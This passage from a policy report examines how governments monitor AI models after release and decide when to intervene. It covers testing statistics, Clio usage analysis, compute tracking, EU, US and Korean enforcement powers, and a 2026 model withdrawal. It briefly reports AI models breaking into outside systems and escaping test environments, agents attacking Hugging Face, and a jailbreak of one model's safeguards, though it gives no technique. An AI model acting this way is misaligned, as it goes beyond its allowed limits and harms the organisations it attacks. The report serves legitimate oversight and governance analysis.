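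For AI, the estimate is likely to be too low because the lists are not independent. Journalists learn about many incidents from the same firms that file the reports. If eight of the ten press incidents were also in the regulator's files, the same calculation would give a total of 25, even if there had been 100. To improve the estimate, officials would need a list that firms had no part in making, such as user complaints or the results of the government's own checks.

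## How governments monitor AI development and use

Incident reports cover only the failures a firm notices and decides to report. To learn about the rest, officials can question firms, test models themselves, study statistics on how people use AI, collect complaints, and track the computing power used to build new models.

### Why testing before release is not enough

Suppose the tutoring chatbot gives a pupil dangerous advice once in every million sessions, and the company runs 10,000 test sessions before launch. The probability that all 10,000 go well is 0.999999^10,000, or about 0.99, so the company has only about a 1% chance of seeing the failure. If the chatbot then handles ten million sessions a day, it will give dangerous advice an average of ten times a day. To have a 95% chance of catching the failure before launch, the company would have needed about three million test sessions.

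A chatbot can also pass every test and still fail often in use. If it failed once in 3,300 sessions, the company would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 tests. At that failure rate, ten million daily sessions would produce about 3,000 failures a day.

These figures assume that test sessions resemble real ones. Testers are more likely to find failures if they concentrate on risky subjects, such as self-harm, but they can only do this for dangers they have thought of. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* accepted that even perfectly designed safety policies would not prevent every serious harm, and therefore recommended collecting reports of harm after release.

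### Questions to firms

Business surveys, such as the one run by the US Census Bureau, can show which industries use AI and what they use it for. But firms can report only the uses they know about. A cram school's head office, for example, may not know that its teachers paste pupils' essays into a free chatbot.

Officials can also ask AI companies for figures from their own records. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposed an initial list of figures, based on what regulators in other industries have found useful. The table gives some of them.

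| Figure | What officials could learn | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users and total volume of use | How fast AI is spreading, and where research is most needed | Coarse; a survey may be enough |
| Use by industry | Whether a critical industry relies too heavily on AI | May show competitors where the gaps in the market are |
| Use by region | How AI affects regional economies | The same |
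| Minutes of downtime a month | How much harm outages could do as reliance grows | Competition already pushes firms to avoid downtime |
| Purpose of requests, such as therapy or screening CVs | Which uses regulators should look at first | May show competitors where the gaps in the market are |

No single company has all of this information. The tutoring company knows what pupils ask its chatbot. The developer that hosts the underlying model processes the same conversations, but its business customers expect it to keep them private. Officials would probably have to question both companies.

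Voluntary requests are quicker and more flexible than legal demands. But they depend on goodwill, so some firms will refuse, as Japan has found, and those that answer most fully may not be typical. Stein and colleagues suggested a 2017 British law as a model for AI. It lets the national statistics office compel businesses to answer its surveys.

The *Interim Report* of Japan's Study Group recommended that the government collect information about the safety of AI models that many people use daily, including how firms along the supply chain handle risks. Officials would publish some of it so that people could choose safer products. But the group warned against officials using their authority arbitrarily, because firms that could not predict what the state would ask for might hold back from developing or selling AI. It therefore wanted requests for cooperation to follow the rule of law and due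 process. The group had a similar concern about firms sharing information with one another, and wanted them to share only what was truly necessary.

The AI Promotion Act does little to settle this worry because it does not say what officials may ask for. If officials put a short, published list of standard questions to every comparable firm, their requests would be more predictable and the answers easier to compare. But officials have to know a fair amount about AI to choose good questions, and a fixed list will miss whatever nobody thought to include.

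### Testing by government institutes

Several governments have set up institutes that can test models without relying on the developer's own results. Britain's AI Security Institute, part of its science and technology ministry, dates from November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release. But the institute has no legal power to make companies hand over a model, and its access was interrupted in September 2026.

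That month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until US authorities had tested them, as Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Both companies released new models on 22 September, apparently before British testers had seen them. A senior US official said the companies were American and that the government had the same policy for every new frontier model. The Trump administration then dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). British access resumed after 17 days.

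The interruption was short, but it showed that an institute without legal powers needs the goodwill of foreign governments as well as companies. A British law requiring access would only partly help, because an American developer might then face conflicting demands from two governments.

The United States is better placed because most of the leading developers are American. Its institute, which the Commerce Department renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, also began with voluntary testing agreements. Japan's AI Safety Institute, founded in February 2024, instead works mainly on testing methods and guidance and cooperates with institutes abroad. The Study Group expected developers, providers and users to carry out most safety tests. This arrangement suits a policy that relies on firms, but it gives the Japanese government less first-hand knowledge of the models its citizens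 use.

Staff shortages limit all of these institutes. The British institute pays less than the private sector. It has recruited well, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri warned it against spreading its technical staff over too many jobs. Shared tools ease the shortage a little. Several national institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software, so they do not each have to write their own.

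Even a well-staffed institute with full access can miss failures that are too rare to appear in testing. Its tests can measure whether a model is able to help with a cyberattack and how hard testers had to work to get round the safeguards, but they can't show how many people will try to misuse the model or what large numbers of teenagers will ask it.

### How Clio turns conversations into statistics

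AI companies have records of real use, but the conversations contain medical worries, business plans and other private matters, which officials would see if they demanded the transcripts. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to extract general patterns from conversations without having staff read them.

Suppose a pupil asks Claude to explain photosynthesis. Clio first has an AI model note attributes of the conversation, such as its language, length and task, which here might be "explain a topic in school biology". The model has instructions to leave out anything private. Clio then converts each task description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups descriptions with similar numbers. The pupil's conversation would probably be grouped with thousands of others about biology homework.

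Next, a model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a summary, again without private details. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Another model then reads the summaries and removes those that still contain private information. Finally, Clio sorts the remaining groups into a hierarchy, so that biology homework might come under science homework, which would come under education. Anthropic's analysts explore the hierarchy on a map, and the company publishes some of what they find.

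Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics were already known. Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a check of 5,000 real conversations, none of the final summaries contained private information. However, *CLIOPATRA* (2026) reports that private information can leak from summaries of this kind, so a government should not treat them as perfectly anonymous.

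Anthropic estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations with this method cost $48.81. At that rate, a service with ten million conversations a day could analyse them all for about $5,000 a day, so cost is not a good reason for a large developer to publish no usage statistics.

### What a government could learn from Clio

The results would help officials see what people use AI for and whether that is changing. In a sample of a million consumer conversations, more than 10% were about building web and mobile apps. Conversations in Japanese were more likely than others to discuss elder care. Anthropic also used Clio to look for unexpected problems before the 2024 US elections and after it released a model that could operate a computer.

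Clio can also expose weaknesses in a company's safeguards. Tamkin and colleagues compared its results with those of Anthropic's automatic filters and found that the filters often missed translations of sexually explicit material and that they wrongly flagged requests for help with job applications. Regulators rarely get information like this. A government could ask a developer to use such a system to answer a specific question, such as how often people ask for advice about extreme dieting, and receive totals without seeing any conversations.

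A government would have to take much of this on trust, because the company chooses the sample, writes the instructions for the models and decides which groups of conversations to publish. The 94% figure comes from invented conversations, and real ones are messier. To rely less on the company, officials could have an auditor add invented conversations on known topics to the data and check whether they appeared in the results in the right proportions. That would test the system, but it would not reveal whether the company had left out an embarrassing group of real conversations.

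The published results also leave out business customers such as the tutoring company, so none of its pupils' conversations would have been included. Clio analyses only what people type and what the model answers. If a pupil became ill after following bad medical advice from the model, the statistics would include the advice but wouldn't record that it had caused an illness.

Clio's most serious limitation is that it can miss rare failures. If a failure happens once in a million sessions, a sample of a million conversations would contain about one example, and Clio would discard it because it does not keep groups that small. Usage statistics are good at showing common behaviour, but much of the case for monitoring after release is based on rare failures. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged that the system is not useful for finding rare behaviour and cannot prove that something never happens.

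Anthropic runs a second version of Clio for its safety work. This version keeps small groups, skips the final privacy check and lets a few authorised staff trace results to individual accounts. It helped the company find and ban a network of automated accounts that were producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation had broken the rules. A government might well want this version because it can identify wrongdoers, but giving officials routine access would amount to surveillance of what people say to chatbots. The public version protects privacy because it cannot trace results to individual accounts.

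Anthropic uses the method in a regular publication, the Economic Index, which began in February 2025 and matches conversations to a US government list of the tasks that make up each occupation. In September 2025, the company added data on business customers who connect to its models through software. In 77% of that use, customers handed a whole task to the model, compared with about half on the consumer service. Officials who saw only the consumer figures would have underestimated how much work firms were automating.

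OpenAI published a study of ChatGPT the same month that classified messages automatically so that no researcher read them. About a tenth of the messages were requests for tutoring or teaching, a finding that would interest education ministries. The study excluded business accounts and users who gave their age as under 18. Excluding children is a sensible way to protect them, but it means that the best public figures on AI tutoring don't cover most schoolchildren.

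### Complaints from the public

People who believe AI has harmed them can complain to a consumer centre or to the regulator for a particular industry. Firms do not control these complaints, which makes them a useful check on what firms themselves report.

Officials may have trouble finding complaints about AI. Japan's local consumer centres enter complaints into a national database called PIO-NET. If a parent complained about bad advice from a tutoring chatbot, the entry might describe a problem with a cram school and not mention AI. Stein and colleagues suggested that governments collect AI cases from industry regulators in one place, and perhaps appoint an ombudsman to receive public reports of harm from AI.

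People also don't complain about harm they cannot see. The Study Group was concerned about biased AI systems that screen job applicants. If such a system rejects someone unfairly, that person will probably get the same letter as every other rejected applicant, and only someone with the results for thousands of applicants could detect the bias.

Complaints, like incident reports, are easier to interpret alongside usage figures. Stein and colleagues call linking such data "interconnected" monitoring. They think governments are best placed to do it because they can obtain information from many companies and combine it with their own data on employment or health. They compare it to how the US drug regulator connects a medicine's effects across the population with what individual doctors observe.

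### Models that anyone can download

All of these methods work less well for openly released models, because the developer has no record of what happens on other people's computers. If the tutoring company ran such a model on rented servers, the cloud company might have some record of the pupils' sessions, but officials would not know whom to ask about a model someone ran at home.

Government institutes can test open models without anyone's permission. The British AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. For hacking, at least, tests of closed models therefore give governments some warning of what people will soon be able to run in private, though the warning time is getting shorter.

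Governments can also look for traces of AI in what people publish. Developers can embed hidden patterns that identify the model in its output, although someone who controls the software may be able to remove them. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026), a pilot study, looked for signs of AI writing in documents that governments had published since 2021. This method needs no data from AI companies and should work just as well when a ministry runs a downloaded model on its own machines. It cannot detect uses that leave no public text, such as military planning or the analysis of tax returns.

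### Use inside the labs

Some of the most important uses of AI may be inside the companies that develop it. A model used only internally has no customers to complain about it and does not appear in published usage statistics. On 29 November 2026, the British institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. Burnham read the passage to a parliamentary committee the next day (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The institute considered it highly uncertain how far the process would go. It also told him that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

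California receives developers' summaries of the catastrophic risk from using their models internally, but METR's staff have seen more at Anthropic than any official is known to have seen. To learn more itself, a government could ask developers how much of their computing power goes to AI systems doing research, or how much of their code AI writes. Companies would be reluctant to share such commercially sensitive figures with a government that might leak them to a competitor. The government would also have to ask often, because a yearly survey could miss an entire generation of models.

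### Tracking computing power

Large training runs are easier to observe than most AI development because they need so much equipment. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations used in training, or of learning that it will reach it. Officials can therefore learn about a model before it exists, which is not possible through user surveys or complaints.

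*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines whether governments could use such tracking to stop dangerous AI development if they decided to. Conditions are fairly favourable at present because a small number of factories make almost all advanced AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Officials could compare developers' reports with chip sales records to find large undeclared clusters.

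Several things could weaken monitoring of computing power. Smuggled chips don't appear in sales records, and developers may learn to spread one training run over many small sites. Training is also becoming more efficient. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low end, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, far below California's threshold and barely above the EU's. At the high end, it would take about 3 × 10²², and neither law would cover it.

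Chip tracking also works much better for monitoring the training of a model than its use. A frontier model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train, but a few are enough to run a copy. Once a dangerous model has been copied, a register of large data centres would be little help in finding the copies.

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development, so he sets a high standard for tracking chips. A country that has to prove to its rivals that it is hiding nothing needs to account for nearly every chip. A much less complete list would still help Japan or California decide which firms to question. But a training report does not show what the finished model can do, so officials would still need to test the model.

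### What governments have adopted

Several sets of official rules now include monitoring after release, mostly by the firms themselves. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the EU's code of practice and the 2024 guidance on generative AI from NIST, the US standards agency, both call for it. Both texts are voluntary. The EU's AI Act and Japan's AI Promotion Act also let officials ask firms for information, but neither law appears to give governments the regular supply of usage figures that Stein and colleagues had in mind.

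There is little evidence on how well the existing duties work. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) found that researchers had rarely examined whether these duties take effect when a deployed AI system causes harm. A law that requires continuous monitoring might still fail if nobody recognises that it covers the harm.

Most countries are also short of the skills to check what firms tell them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed the arrangements that 24 countries had published by the end of August 2026. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and verifying compliance. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for overseeing open-source AI, or for sharing reports of incidents and near misses. Because the assessment relied on public information, it could have missed confidential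 work by security agencies, or credited countries for offices that have a legal mandate but hardly any engineers.

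## When and how governments intervene

Once officials have an incident report, a bad test result or a series of complaints, they must decide whether to act. An intervention is any government step aimed at a particular firm or system, from a written question to withdrawal from the market. A trigger is the finding or event that allows or requires the government to intervene.

### Five kinds of trigger

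| Trigger | Example | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm has occurred | Japan's AI Promotion Act calls for analysis of cases in which AI infringed people's rights | Officials have a real event to investigate | It comes too late for the first victims |
| Harm is likely | The EU can order urgent measures where there is a risk of serious damage | Officials can prevent the harm | Officials have to make predictions, and some will be wrong |
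| A measured capability | A test shows that a model can carry out serious cyberattacks | It works before release | A capable model may never do any harm |
| A broken promise | California can fine a large developer for departing from its own safety framework | Officials can compare conduct with a text | Firms can promise less |
| Refusal to answer | The EU can fine a developer for withholding information | It is easy to prove | A firm may refuse for reasons unrelated to danger |

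If a tutoring chatbot leaks pupils' addresses, few people will object to an investigation. The families would have preferred officials to act earlier, perhaps when a security researcher warned that the database was exposed. But officials would then have been acting on a prediction that the company could reasonably have disputed.

Capability tests are possible only once a model exists. Before then, governments can use computing power as a proxy for capability, as Belfield (2024) explained in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Computing power is a reasonable basis for asking questions about a model but too crude to justify taking it off the market.

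A fine for refusing to answer is an indirect penalty, one imposed for ignoring a government demand or order rather than for the underlying conduct. Refusal is weak evidence of danger, but the other triggers for intervention often depend on penalising it. If the tutoring company can ignore questions without penalty, officials may never find out whether it leaked anything or broke a promise.

### A worked decision

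Suppose a ministry believes that 2% of AI tutoring services have a serious problem, such as regularly giving pupils dangerous advice. It watches for a jump in complaints, which occurs at 90% of services with the problem and 5% of those without it. These numbers are invented, but the method works with others.

Out of 10,000 services, 200 have the problem. Complaints jump at 180 of those and at 490 of the 9,800 services without it. A service where complaints jump therefore has a 180 in 670 chance of having the problem, or about 27%. The signal is fairly accurate, but most of the services it flags are fine because serious problems are rare.

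The ministry then tests the flagged services. If the test is as accurate as the first signal and its errors are independent of the signal's, it flags 162 of the 180 bad services and about 25 of the 490 sound ones. A service that fails both checks has about an 87% chance of having the problem.

Suppose the problem would cause a loss of 1,000, in any unit, and suspending the service would prevent half of it. The expected benefit of suspension is 500 times the chance that the problem exists, which is about 134 after one signal and 434 after two. If suspension itself causes a loss of 300, because pupils lose their tutor and the company loses income, the benefit exceeds the loss only when the chance is above 60%. The ministry should therefore suspend the service only after the second signal.

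An inquiry that costs 5 is worth opening as soon as complaints jump, because it supplies the second signal. About 28% of the flagged services will also fail the test, and suspending one of those brings an expected net gain of 134 (434 minus 300), so the inquiry is worth about 37 on average. Testing every service without waiting for complaints would not be worthwhile, because the ministry would then need two tests to reach 87%, and the expected gain from the first would be only about 2.

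The answer depends on the assumptions. If complaints and the test both relied on the firm's own logs, they might share the same errors, and the second signal would add little information. If the loss were 10,000, the break-even chance would fall to 6%, so the ministry should suspend after the first signal.

Suspension is harder to justify when harm spreads quickly. Suppose so much damage occurs while officials run their test that a later suspension averts only a quarter of the loss. The expected benefit of suspending after two signals is then about 217, less than the cost of 300. The first signal alone is too weak to justify suspending earlier. A smaller step can still be worthwhile. If making the company switch off health advice for a month cost 50 and averted a quarter of the loss, its expected benefit after the first signal would be about 67, so the ministry should do it at once.

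### Responsive regulation

Governments also have to consider how a firm will react. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that regulators start with persuasion and escalate when a firm refuses to cooperate. They drew the responses as a pyramid. Most cases end at the base, where officials persuade the firm to fix the problem. The higher levels are warnings, fines, criminal charges, and finally suspension or loss of the firm's licence. The regulator moves back down when the firm cooperates.

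The argument for trying persuasion before punishment is that firms break rules for different reasons, which a regulator cannot see in advance. Some misunderstand the rules, and punishing them makes them defensive and less open. Others expect to profit from breaking the rules, and they will exploit a regulator that only persuades. Escalating gradually lets the regulator treat each firm according to how it responds.

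Persuasion works on the calculating firms only if the sanctions for ignoring it are credible. Suppose a developer would lose $50 million by delaying a release to fix a flaw. A $1 million fine, the most California can impose for one violation of SB 53, would not make the delay worthwhile even if it were certain. A 10% chance of a $1 billion fine would, because the expected penalty is $100 million. The EU could impose a fine of that size on a company with about $33 billion in annual turnover.

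Because there are few frontier developers, officials can get to know each firm and remember how it behaved, which suits this method. But if hospitals and ministries rely on a firm's model and have few alternatives, the firm may doubt that the government would withdraw it. Officials who deal with the same few people for years may also become too sympathetic to them. To counter this, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups access to the regulator's information and a seat in the negotiations, which would be difficult when much of that information is a trade secret or a security risk.

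A more serious objection is that climbing the pyramid can take months, while OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The method also responds to a firm's attitude, and a fully cooperative firm can still have a dangerous model. Ayres and Braithwaite's approach lets regulators address both problems by starting higher up the pyramid when the danger is grave. But regulators then need a way to identify grave danger, so responsive regulation cannot replace a good trigger.

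### The European Union's powers

The EU's system for general-purpose models resembles the pyramid. The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first tool of choice. If dialogue is not enough, it may use its formal powers, which took effect on 2 August 2026.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that those powers escalate too. The Commission can first demand documents, then evaluate the model, and finally request changes. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), which sets out the procedure, its evaluators can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer disable logs that would track what the evaluators did. Apollo Research and Transluce, which work at OpenAI by invitation, have much narrower access.

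Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to take measures to reduce a systemic risk if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This step is more drastic but has a vaguer condition, since the article requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". The developer may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding before closing the matter.

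A developer that ignores these requests risks a fine. The European Commission's text of *Article 101* caps fines for a large developer at 3% of worldwide turnover, whether it breaks the Act, gives misleading information, refuses access to a model or fails to carry out a requested measure. The article contains no lower cap for refusing information or access, though Christoph gives one of 1%.

In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, which can include keeping a model off the market. It must see a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and find on first examination that the developer appears to have broken the Act. This threshold suits fast-moving harm fairly well because it does not require proof, but it would not cover a dangerous model from a firm that had broken no rule.

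The technology industry opposed this power when the Commission published a draft, but the Commission kept it. In its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation* (2026), the trade association CCIA Europe argued that the AI Act allows interim measures only against AI systems, meaning finished products, and not against the models inside them. It also objected that firms would have no right to be heard. Blocking one model could disrupt many products that depend on it, and for open-source models a block might be technically impossible.

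A recital to the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, partly addresses the complaint about hearings. It says that model developers should have the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product checks. That law normally gives a firm at least ten working days to respond before authorities act. In urgent cases, authorities may act first but must hear the firm as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. CCIA Europe's argument that the Commission exceeded its powers is harder to dismiss, and a court may have to settle it.

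### The first European cases

The Commission had investigated generative AI before it gained these powers. In January 2026, it used a different law, the Digital Services Act, to open a case against X over sexualised images made with Grok, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes.

The AI Act's first real test came after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the Office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how firms monitor the use of their models. So far this follows the pyramid closely, since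 the Office asked informally before using a power backed by fines.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open that month or in January. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. It also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations.

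The main dispute is over jurisdiction. The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' models were in testing when they reached the internet. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption applies, the EU will be able to intervene after harm has happened, but not when the harm began in testing, as it did here. That would be a large gap, given how much developers use new models internally.

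Even if the Commission wins that argument, it may not move quickly. Christoph points out that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining its powers under the Digital Services Act, but none of the early proceedings under that law led to a fine in the first year. The AI Office also has fewer staff than its task requires. Christoph cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

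### South Korea and the Federal Trade Commission

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has much weaker penalties. The science ministry can investigate suspected violations and order a firm to stop or correct them. Fines can be up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which a large developer could easily afford. They apply to firms that disobey an order or fail to tell users they are dealing with generative AI, and to large foreign firms that fail to appoint a representative in Korea.

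The ministry has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. During this grace period, it plans to investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious human rights violations. This gives firms time to learn the new law and officials a clear criterion for making exceptions. However, these investigations would begin only after harm has occurred, and even after the grace period the ministry will have little to threaten a reluctant firm with beyond bad publicity.

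The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against AI firms for unfair or deceptive business practices, though it has no special powers over AI. It therefore usually acts when a firm has broken a promise to consumers. In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

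If a firm ignores a demand for information from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a court can order it to comply, so the agency can obtain information that a voluntary system would not. But the FTC generally cannot fine a firm for a first deceptive act. It must first obtain an order against the firm and can then seek penalties if the firm violates that order, a process better suited to misleading safety claims than to emergencies.

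### The June 2026 withdrawal

The most drastic intervention so far relied on none of these laws. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's newest and most powerful models. The ban also applied inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

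Ten days earlier, the White House had issued an executive order that seemed to rule this out. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the order let developers of certain advanced models give the government up to 30 days to review them before release, and expressly created no licensing requirement. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argued that the letter imposed the mandatory approval system the order had disclaimed, with even less process.

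The government and Anthropic agreed that someone had found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards in Fable, but disagreed about how serious it was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. He said the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic said that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities. It added that the government had known about these before the release, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

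If Anthropic was right about the other models, the withdrawal would have achieved little, because attackers could have switched to one of them. In the worked example, suspension averted half the loss. If it averted only 5%, its expected benefit after two signals would fall from 434 to about 43, far below its cost. Even strong evidence that a product is dangerous does not justify withdrawing it if withdrawal leaves the danger unchanged. If Sacks was right, the case for acting was much stronger. The public could not tell who was right, because the government published neither a standard for judging jailbreaks nor its evidence about this one.

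The choice of target also looked arbitrary. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. In February, it had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, welcomed the June letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. These facts don't prove that the decision was political, but that suspicion would have been easier to test if the government had published its conditions for intervening.

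### The legal basis for the letter

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule usually requires, and the government does not publish it. Commerce had regularly sent these letters to chip companies that sold to China, but according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the breadth of this order was unprecedented.

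Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it four days later. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, but applied to foreign nationals from every country. It did not explain which military uses the models made possible. It also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubted that either provision was enough, because someone who asks Fable a question receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. Commerce itself had treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

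Commerce could reply that access to a model exposes more than access to ordinary software. Users can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a rival on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese companies do this. But the export rules exclude ordinary compiled programs from the relevant controls, even though skilled engineers can, with much work, reconstruct source code from them. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access to controlled technology under the export rules, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

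A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the letter.

### What the government did next

The withdrawal made requests from the administration harder to refuse. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would initially release its GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). This fits Ayres and Braithwaite's theory that a credible sanction makes persuasion effective. It also shows a danger the theory has to guard against, because a government that has used a severe power without explaining itself can then obtain concessions informally, and nobody can appeal against them once the company has agreed.

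In early August, the administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework for reviewing new models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress called the framework voluntary "in name only" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered.

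After the attack on Hugging Face, two members of Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, as DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported. The bill would let the federal cybersecurity agency order frontier developers to add ways to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. A commentary in CyberScoop argued that the problem was not that simple to fix. A kill switch would speed up a response, but Anthropic withdrew Fable within hours without one. The June case lacked a public rule for deciding when to shut a model down.

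### Acting too late and acting arbitrarily

The best argument for acting on weak evidence is that some harms are permanent. Barnett classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. If a developer is about to let anyone download such a model, a government that waits for certainty may lose its only chance to intervene, while a mistaken two-week delay would only postpone the release.

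The argument is weaker for a model like Fable, which ran on servers that Anthropic controlled and could disconnect. Unless attackers were already exploiting the jailbreak, the government could probably have waited a few days for a second team to test it and compare it with GPT-5.5. Governments should therefore need less evidence to delay an irreversible release than to withdraw a service they can stop later.

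Arbitrary action also does harm beyond the firm concerned. An industry source told Axios that foreign customers would hesitate to buy American AI if they thought Washington could switch it off (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Arbitrary action could also weaken firm-led transparency. If a company can lose its best product without warning after telling officials about a jailbreak, companies will tell officials less, and testers may lose their access. If the government publishes what triggers intervention, a firm can report a minor flaw and still predict what will happen.

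In an essay published days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had himself called for the government to have power to block models that outside assessment found unacceptably dangerous. He also wanted safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein thinks Congress must provide those safeguards through proper standards and a defined process.

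### Reasons, appeals and reversal

| | EU fine | EU interim measure | US letter of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published trigger | A breach of the AI Act, or failure to comply with a request | Urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach | None for jailbreaks or hacking ability |
| Chance to respond first | At least 21 days | Not in urgent cases | No formal hearing |
| Access to evidence | All documents behind the findings, with redactions | The procedural rules do not guarantee it at this stage | None under the letter |
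| Court review | The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine | EU courts can review it | Very limited |

Governments often have good reason to keep the details of a security flaw secret, but they can still explain a decision. Just Security suggested that Commerce publish the nature of the threat, the steps that would remove it and the likelihood that other models had the same weakness, none of which requires describing the jailbreak. For material that must stay secret, the EU's rules let a firm's outside lawyers and technical experts see the unredacted file if they promise not to share it, even with the firm, though a few documents may be withheld from them too.

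The June letter is hard to appeal because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions under it from the usual law on challenging federal agencies in court. A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it will struggle to argue that the decision was merely unreasonable. Free speech law might offer more protection. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether model weights are speech, but wants any licensing system for them to include First Amendment protections. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court promptly and prove its case, so that a ban could not last indefinitely without review.

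An urgent order should also have an end date and state what the firm must do to have it lifted. The EU's procedural rules are weaker on this point than on others because they set no maximum length for interim measures. The rules on closing and reopening formal proceedings are better. The Commission must close a case if it finds no grounds for a decision, but it can reopen the case if the firm misled it or broke its commitments, or if the risks changed significantly.

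Quick appeals can justify earlier government intervention by reducing the cost of wrongful suspensions. In the worked example, suspending a service after one signal had an expected benefit of 134 and a cost of 300. The benefit fell short mostly because 73% of the flagged services were sound. If a review could reliably clear those services after a tenth of the suspension period, each wrongful suspension would cost 30. The average cost would then fall to about 102, and the ministry could justify suspending after the first signal.

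## How Japan's approach fared and why it is being revised

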